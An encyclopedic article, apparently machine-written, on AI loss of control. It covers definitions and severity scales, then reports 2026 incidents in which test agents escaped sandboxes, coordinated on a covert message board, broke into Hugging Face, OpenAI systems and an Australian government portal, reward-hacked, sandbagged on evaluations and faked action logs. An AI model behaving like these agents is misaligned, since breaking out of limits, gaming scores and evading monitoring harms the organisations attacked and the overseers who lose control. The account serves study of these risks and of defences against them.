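# Losing track of an AI system: scenarios and incidents in which governments must decide how to respond

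## What it means to lose control of an AI system

In AI safety and policy, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition follows the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The worry goes back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. It has become more pressing with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent on the open internet can act on computers that its developer (the company or state body that trained it) neither owns nor monitors, and a government may have to choose a response before anyone knows what the agent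 is trying to do.

In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, and that AI could cause harm without ever "meaning" to.

Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system would need abilities that could defeat human oversight and a propensity to use them that way, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. An agent with a cloud-computing account might start new servers and copy its own model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with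 a copy can run) to them. A customer-service chatbot has no such opportunity. People can also lose control passively, by handing over so many decisions to AI that their oversight becomes nominal. This can happen without any single event that would call for an emergency response. Active loss of control, in which a system itself acts to undermine control, is the form that raises the question of how to respond immediately.

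### Competing definitions

Definitions of loss of control vary in how severe the failure must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, research agendas and policy reports and found no agreement among them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

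These definitions differ on a case that Stix and colleagues discuss, in which a coding agent wiped a live database although its users had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European code and the American bill both cover this case, but the Singapore wording does not, because the users had no trouble taking back control. The meaning of the term affects what a company has to tell the state of California, because Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report.

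The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described loss of control using the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether cases where recovery is possible but costly would qualify. The 2026 edition counts them as loss of control if recovery is "extremely costly".

People use the term much more loosely in public debate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He gave the example of the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hindustan Times, which reported the remark, also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. These incidents are misbehaviour that somebody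 noticed and usually stopped, not loss of control in the strict sense. The count would also rise if people became more willing to report incidents, even if the systems behaved no differently.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues asked what outcomes writers have in mind when they describe AI systems out of control. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and kept passages that described a causal chain in some detail and fitted at least one of four published definitions. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to put a monetary value on the outcome. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The remaining four are a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

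The researchers then placed the 12 on a chart with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Economic cost stands in for both, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Extinction, at a cost of $550 trillion, scores 100. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71. The researchers took their lower boundary from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Adjusted for inflation, that threshold is about $1.4 billion, which scores 62.

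Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the national threshold and is easy to stop. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here, including one in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt, and engineers pull machines offline while the system resists removal. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, and only the four extinction scenarios fall into this category. They use the term "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees, and class the wiped database as a deviation.

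The vocabulary is useful, but the chart supports it less firmly than it seems to. The researchers had no separate estimate of persistence, so they used the same dollar figure on both axes, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. The chart therefore has no place for a system that does little damage but that nobody can switch off, or for one that does enormous damage in an hour and then stops. A government deciding on containment would need to tell those two apart. The gap below $30 billion may also exist because people who write scenarios seldom write about small disasters. The threshold was also a choice. The same 2011 assessment set the bar for floods and earthquakes at $100 million, so an AI incident costing $500 million would be a national event by that standard but a deviation by the chart's. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, acknowledges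 that the categories are approximate.

Stix and colleagues also point out that loss of control can happen gradually, a difficulty that no threshold removes. People may be unable to say when they lost control, and a contained deviation may be an early sign of something larger.

### Why a system's aims are hard to establish

Developers cannot look up what goal an AI agent is pursuing, which makes it much harder to respond when they lose control of one. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the weights, and because the score depends on what the model does, models with quite different goals can earn the same score.

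Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. In every training level the coin was in the same place, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward during training, so the developers could not have determined from the agent's record which goal it had learned. In another experiment, the score was a poor measure of what people wanted. Human feedback on answers made models better at convincing evaluators that they were right, but did not make them right more often. A model that pursues aims its developer did not intend is called misaligned. Reward hacking is getting a high score by means the designers did not intend.

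Testing can miss failures because tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet. The coin-collecting agent would have passed any number of tests with the coin in its usual place. Models are also increasingly able to recognize when they are being tested. In one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 considered in its written reasoning whether the task was a test and whether it should do badly on purpose. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an account of its pre-deployment testing, reports that frontier models, the most capable of their time, are also becoming harder to oversee.

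A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and broken into real organisations. The prompt had told them that they had no internet access. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the oldest of the three models recognised that the target was real and kept attacking. A newer one, Mythos 5, noted that its actions would be a real attack, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The first two attacks would have looked much the same to the organisations targeted,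 but they raise different concerns about what each model might do next, because the first model knew the harm was real and the second wrongly believed it was in a simulation.

Even full access to an AI system may not reveal why it behaved as it did. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after a reset of its working context, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but said it was uncertain. OpenAI had trained the model and had time to examine it. A government in the first hours of an incident has less information, and must also consider that a person may have told the system to do what it is doing.

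### The decisions an incident forces

RAND, an American research organisation, advised the British government in 2025 on preparing for loss of control, and the House of Lords Library sorts its recommendations under detection, escalation, and containment with mitigation. Seen from the position of the people in charge, an incident breaks down further into decision points, moments when someone with authority must choose between courses of action that close off others:

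1. Noticing. Someone has to decide that odd activity deserves an investigation.
2. Attribution, which means establishing who or what caused the incident and whether it was deliberate.
3. Judging the system's aims, usually on thin evidence.
4. Settling who decides, when the developer, the owner of the affected computers and several public bodies may all have a claim.
5. Containment: stopping the system from acting or spreading, before or without removing it.
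6. Notification, or telling affected parties and authorities that an incident has happened.
7. Restoring service, and deciding what must change first.

The order is not fixed. Containment often cannot wait for attribution, and the question of who decides can come up at every step.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, went through all seven on a small scale. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the institute ran one cybersecurity test 122 times across seven frontier models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure what an attacker could get out of them. In 10 runs, an agent went after real targets, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used software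 project and invented several online identities to win over the project's maintainer, who refused. Another agent left behind account credentials that agents in later runs found and used.

An agent's use of Tor, a tool that hides the origin of internet traffic, exposed the activity. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers, investigated, declared an incident and contained it within about an hour of discovery. The institute could attribute the actions fairly easily because it had launched every run itself. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There was also little doubt about who could stop a test on the institute's own machines. The institute told the public on 4 August. It also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*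 (2026) describes how it resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. The lack of such monitoring in July was an institutional failure, meaning a fault in rules, incentives, reporting or authority rather than in the AI system.

Only the system's aims remain unclear. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, and the institute regards the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The institute still does not know when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. On Apollo's scale, the incident was a deviation, with limited effects that the institute could contain.

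It is also the closest publicly documented case to a government losing track of an AI system, and even here companies had built the models. Companies also built the models in the other incidents that Hindustan Times lists, which involve OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba. As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a government losing track of a model it built itself. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a state would have good reasons to keep such a case secret. In the documented cases, and in most of the fiction and the exercises, a company builds the system and the state pays for it, uses it or supervises it. Officials then have to make decisions about a system when the company holds the weights and logs and employs the engineers.

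### Disagreement over likelihood

Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. Sceptics argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents lost track of their progress on long tasks and adapted poorly to obstacles.

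The events of July have weakened that reassurance, because agents that run false identities on the live internet and reuse one another's accounts are adapting to obstacles fairly well. The argument from monitoring held up better, at least at AISI, where an alert led to containment within the hour, although the test had already been running since 25 July.

Several worried people close to the technology have estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that people may lose control of AI that improves itself. The estimates are personal judgements,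 and they concern extinction, which is only the most extreme form of loss of control.

Stix and colleagues think it very likely that society will face a loss-of-control threat at some point, though they give an argument for this rather than a number. They expect AI to grow more capable, and economic and strategic pressure to push it into critical uses with wide permissions. A single malfunction or misaligned aim could then be enough to cause a disaster. To prevent this permanently, every such system would have to run without a serious fault for its whole service life, a standard that no complex technology has met. The argument is little help in predicting whether the threat will arrive in two years or fifty, or how bad it will be. Their conclusion would be true even if the only threats were a series of limited incidents that people contained.

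*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI transformative and expects its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argues that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to treating AI as something like a separate species in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The newer essay takes seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. It also describes a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones; expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote in their first trials.

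Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as one defence among many. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to be central, together with serious reform of existing institutions. They do not estimate the probability of losing control, and their argument does not depend on it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case neither aligning the models nor trying to keep them out of the wrong hands can be the only protection.

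## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the private American company behind ChatGPT, had built the agents and ran them on its own computers. It had the authority to stop them at any time, but for more than a week it did not know what they were doing. Hugging Face shut the intruder out without learning who it was.

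The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks that measure how well an agent can find and use security flaws in software. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a more restricted form, played a smaller part. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access, but the agents escaped their test environment.

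### Early warnings, May to July

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in May. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept working and tried, without success, to get around its restrictions. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in shared software asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and over time the notes became a message board, which OpenAI had never intended.

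By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of this access at about that time. The leaders who would handle the security incident in July did not know about the message board.

A second warning came on 27 June, a day after agents in an ExploitGym run had gained administrator control of the shared software. A security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the test. They found that the agents were using the software as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but alerts about hacking may have looked normal to staff who knew the agents were taking a hacking test.

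The agents kept their access for another week, until their activity grew so heavy that the shared software stopped working late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found unauthorised administrator accounts. They took the software offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system and reported a flaw to its maker, JFrog. The rebuild also wiped the message board, which the people in charge did not know existed.

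OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, after responders had fixed the weakness they knew about. The responders gave the same models the same kind of task, and early the next day agents were on the internet again. The decision to restart was the last point at which OpenAI could easily have prevented the intrusion, and OpenAI made it without information that one of its teams had held since May.

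### The intrusion

Three outside researchers later went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. Roughly 1,200 of them found a new message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to the others.

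The break-in began on Saturday 11 July. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for other internal systems and some internal data.

The number of agents taking part fell sharply early on 12 July because a large share of their runs ended, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The agents still running took the code repositories that night. Hugging Face, the victim, contained the attack by cutting off their access on 13 July, though it helped somewhat that many runs had already ended.

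On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. The company did not know which model powered the agents, but suggested either a commercial model whose protections someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, and the company did not raise the possibility of an accident during a developer's own test. An AI-run attack by criminals or a foreign state could have left much the same traces.

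OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. By then its agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems. A security alert on 19 July finally led to an investigation, but five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping the test. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and took over a research cluster. To regain control, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and block 311 places where they had been leaving messages.

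On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, but OpenAI does not say when, or whether anyone at Hugging Face had understood what it meant.

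Hugging Face therefore faced an unidentified attacker for nine days, the last seven after it had cut off access. The FBI was in the same position for at least four days, if it was among the law enforcement agencies that Hugging Face had notified by 16 July. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. OpenAI's report later confirmed that the company had not recognised its part in the hack until 20 July, the day before it informed the public.

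### Analysing the attack without American models

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted AI models to help work out what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the company had tried a model from an unnamed leading US developer.

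Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Running the model on its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one.

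A government agency investigating such an attack could run into the same filters unless it had arranged access beforehand. It might also hesitate to send evidence to an AI company whose own model could be the attacker.

### What the agents were trying to do

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents were trying to pass the test by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. It names three other patterns that contributed: the agents persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took up one another's goals.

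Several findings support this reading. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar conduct. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. During one of the training runs for the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch.

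Wijk and colleagues write that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored, and much less for the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. However, they believed that the scoring program would check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

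The agents' written reasoning shows how they adopted one another's goals. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's servers but stopped because its task did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to join what they called clearly unethical hacking, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

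Hugging Face also concluded, from about 17,600 recovered actions, that the agents were trying to steal test solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). This is useful support but not fully independent, because Hugging Face knew about OpenAI's test when it wrote the analysis.

The reasoning that the agents wrote before acting is the best evidence of their aims, but it has limits. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contain faked records of the agents' actions. The fakes they found were small trials that the agents said were meant to fool the automatic scorer, never a human reader, but the reviewers could not rule out having missed more convincing ones. They also relied on AI systems that they call often unreliable to read much of the material, and they could not run the research model themselves.

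None of the critics has argued that the agents had a secret aim beyond the test. The disagreement is over how reassuring the official account is. Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts are evidence against the first point, because many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* objects to calling the agents rogue at all, arguing that they were doing what their developers had designed them to do.

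Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks how far a more capable model would go for a good score, and whether it would resist if OpenAI tried to switch it off. The outside review could not answer this because its agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's findings give some reason for concern, since some agents stopped working on their tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. An agent that does this can cause a great deal of damage even if its goal is harmless, and a defender would have trouble telling it from a hostile one.

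### The response in Washington

The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. No agency publicly identified the attacker before the two companies did. Neither Reuters nor Hugging Face mentions involvement by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps companies defend their networks, though it may have helped without publicity.

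At the White House, officials briefed Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the following week to press for a quick release of the company's latest model.

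The administration also planned to meet AI companies on 4 August about testing their models. Al Jazeera's *White House to meet AI firms on advanced model safety* describes the meeting as part of a voluntary scheme, set up by an executive order of 2 June, that would give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme would not have covered the model that caused most of the trouble, because the trouble arose during internal testing and OpenAI never intended to release the model.

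The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity wrote to Altman on 31 July to ask for a briefing. In the letter, published by House Homeland Security Democrats (2026), they said they were concerned that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice in real time. They also raised the problem of safety filters that block defenders. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* also lists a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence among the responses. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) mentions an investigation by the state of Alabama.

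OpenAI presented every pause in its tests and training as its own decision. By September, after two pauses, President Trump had agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump still considered fears about AI overblown and said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

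### Loss of control or poor isolation

Others shared Stuart Russell's view that the intrusion was a significant loss of control. Gardels wrote in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, an introduction to a podcast with Russell, that experts had not expected such a thing for decades, if ever. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called it a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control. It used "loss of control" to mean an AI acting on its own in ways that its developers did not intend, which is one of the looser uses of the term.

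Others saw mainly a badly secured test. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, said OpenAI had relied on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start. A long task can create new risks as an agent gains new abilities, and Alabi argued that each change should prompt a fresh decision about whether to continue. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Agents that should have been separate shared the same software and login, and OpenAI had seen them misuse that software at least three times before the break-in.

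Better isolation might well have prevented the attack. But poor isolation explains less well why the agents broke into another company once they were out, since most software that gains internet access by mistake does not do that. The agents also found new flaws, unknown even to the software's maker, soon after OpenAI had closed the old ones. A defence that depends on having no undiscovered flaws is weak against agents that are good at finding them. After the incident, OpenAI tested the same kind of task with the instructions and software setup it uses in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

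Under the strict definition, the incident was still not a loss of control, because OpenAI could stop the test runs and lock away the model's weights once it understood what was happening. The economist Samuel Hammond, cited by Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as this one did, from a truly rogue one that has escaped its developer's servers and is acting to evade human control. On Apollo Research's scale, the intrusion was probably a deviation. OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research without giving a figure, and the known damage to Hugging Face was limited.

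Russell's wording fits the period before 20 July better than the incident as a whole. OpenAI had the means to stop the agents throughout, but it could not respond to an attack it had not noticed. During those days, OpenAI's ability to switch the attacker off made little practical difference to Hugging Face and the FBI.

### Why OpenAI noticed so late

OpenAI had a monitoring system that could have caught the agents. It used AI to read other models' reasoning and flag bad behaviour, and it covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says that a newer version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had improved that version with knowledge of the incident, so the estimate may be somewhat generous. OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models without adding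 closer supervision to compensate.

The runs were also largely unattended. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once, which move so fast and produce so much data that staff sometimes cannot keep up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company failed to act on what it had seen. Different people knew different parts of what had happened, and nobody was clearly responsible for putting them together. OpenAI has since promised to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear in July.

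The two companies also had no shared channel for reporting incidents involving AI agents. They linked the agents to the attack because OpenAI happened to find credentials belonging to a company that had already announced a hack. If that company had not disclosed the hack, or if the agents had not left files containing the credentials, the attack might have remained unexplained for much longer. Tech Policy Press' *The real lesson of OpenAI's rogue agent isn't alignment* argues that no company can secure AI agents alone, and that securing them will take the kind of cooperation the internet already depends on.

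Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from OpenAI, which, Platformer notes, was not obliged to publish so much detail. The outside reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, worked there for six days and were unpaid except for free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text, although they say that no unexplained removal affected their conclusions. They could not examine the warnings in May or judge how OpenAI had investigated the incident. As a result, no outsider has publicly assessed the decisions that allowed the tests to continue.

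METR, the research group where two of the three reviewers work, wants AI companies to track such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI has acknowledged that neither it nor the rest of the field has a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

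### OpenAI's changes and the September pause

OpenAI shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, apart from one further version that it found and stopped on 29 July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The incident was only part of the reason, as OpenAI had also found signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have crossed the highest threshold for cyber risk in the company's safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

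OpenAI separated its test systems more strictly from the internet and from each other. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for stopping when they recognise that a task is impossible.

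An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. OpenAI had asked an agent to find obscure information without using the internet. When its searches failed, the agent looked for a way around the restrictions, reached an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown did not work. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, much faster than in July but far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for its most serious alerts.

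OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap. Condon reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. On a Department of Education site, agents had found and used access keys, though they gathered only public information. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack one of the department's sites. OpenAI has not confirmed this. In another case, agents had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI warned the agencies involved. The commission said that the agents had obtained no confidential information, and the Department of Education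 found no sign of any effect on its website or databases.

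## Australia, 2026: a government learns late of an AI agent in its systems

On 24 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website three months earlier. The site published statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test, so only OpenAI could have stopped it. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, ran the website but did not know about the intrusion until OpenAI emailed the agency. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called it the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's computer systems.

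Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages record how officials reacted. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, a magazine published by the Australian Computer Society, has arranged them into a timeline.

### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way in. Marles compared this to climbing a fence that was not particularly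 high.

The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, so both dates appear in accounts of the case. KBIA's date of 18 July is a month too late.

The portal had a flaw that let anyone send instructions to the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. The agent used it to read parts of the internal program files and settings, get a list of files, and create and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything or kept a way back in. The non-public material it saw was aggregate statistics and internal file names. Marles said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public.

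ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that the portal where the agent happened to be holds no individual or financial records. That is partly why the damage was small. The same flaw on a server holding patient files would have been far more serious.

Officials were at first too reassuring about the agents' other activity. Albanese named three more bodies whose websites OpenAI's models might have interacted with, including the Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles said these interactions appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age. That description is hard to reconcile with the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

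### Where the time went

Ninety-seven days passed between the break-in and the public announcement. The table counts calendar days in Australian Eastern time.

| Step | Dates | Days | Responsible for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI, though Services Australia also missed the intrusion |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
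| Email to its discovery | 10 to 11 September | 1 (about 36 hours) | Services Australia |
| Discovery to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 | Services Australia |
| Confirmation to the prime minister's office and national cyber officials | 15 to 19 September | 4 | Services Australia and the minister's office |
| Prime minister's office to public announcement | 19 to 24 September | 5 | Federal government |

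OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days and the government for 14. The documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. If it recorded it earlier, it noticed the intrusion sooner and stayed silent for more than 29 days.

The portal stayed online, with the flaw unfixed, for 88 days after the break-in. For the last 34 of those days, OpenAI knew about the flaw and Services Australia either did not know or was still checking. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

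### The email and the government's response

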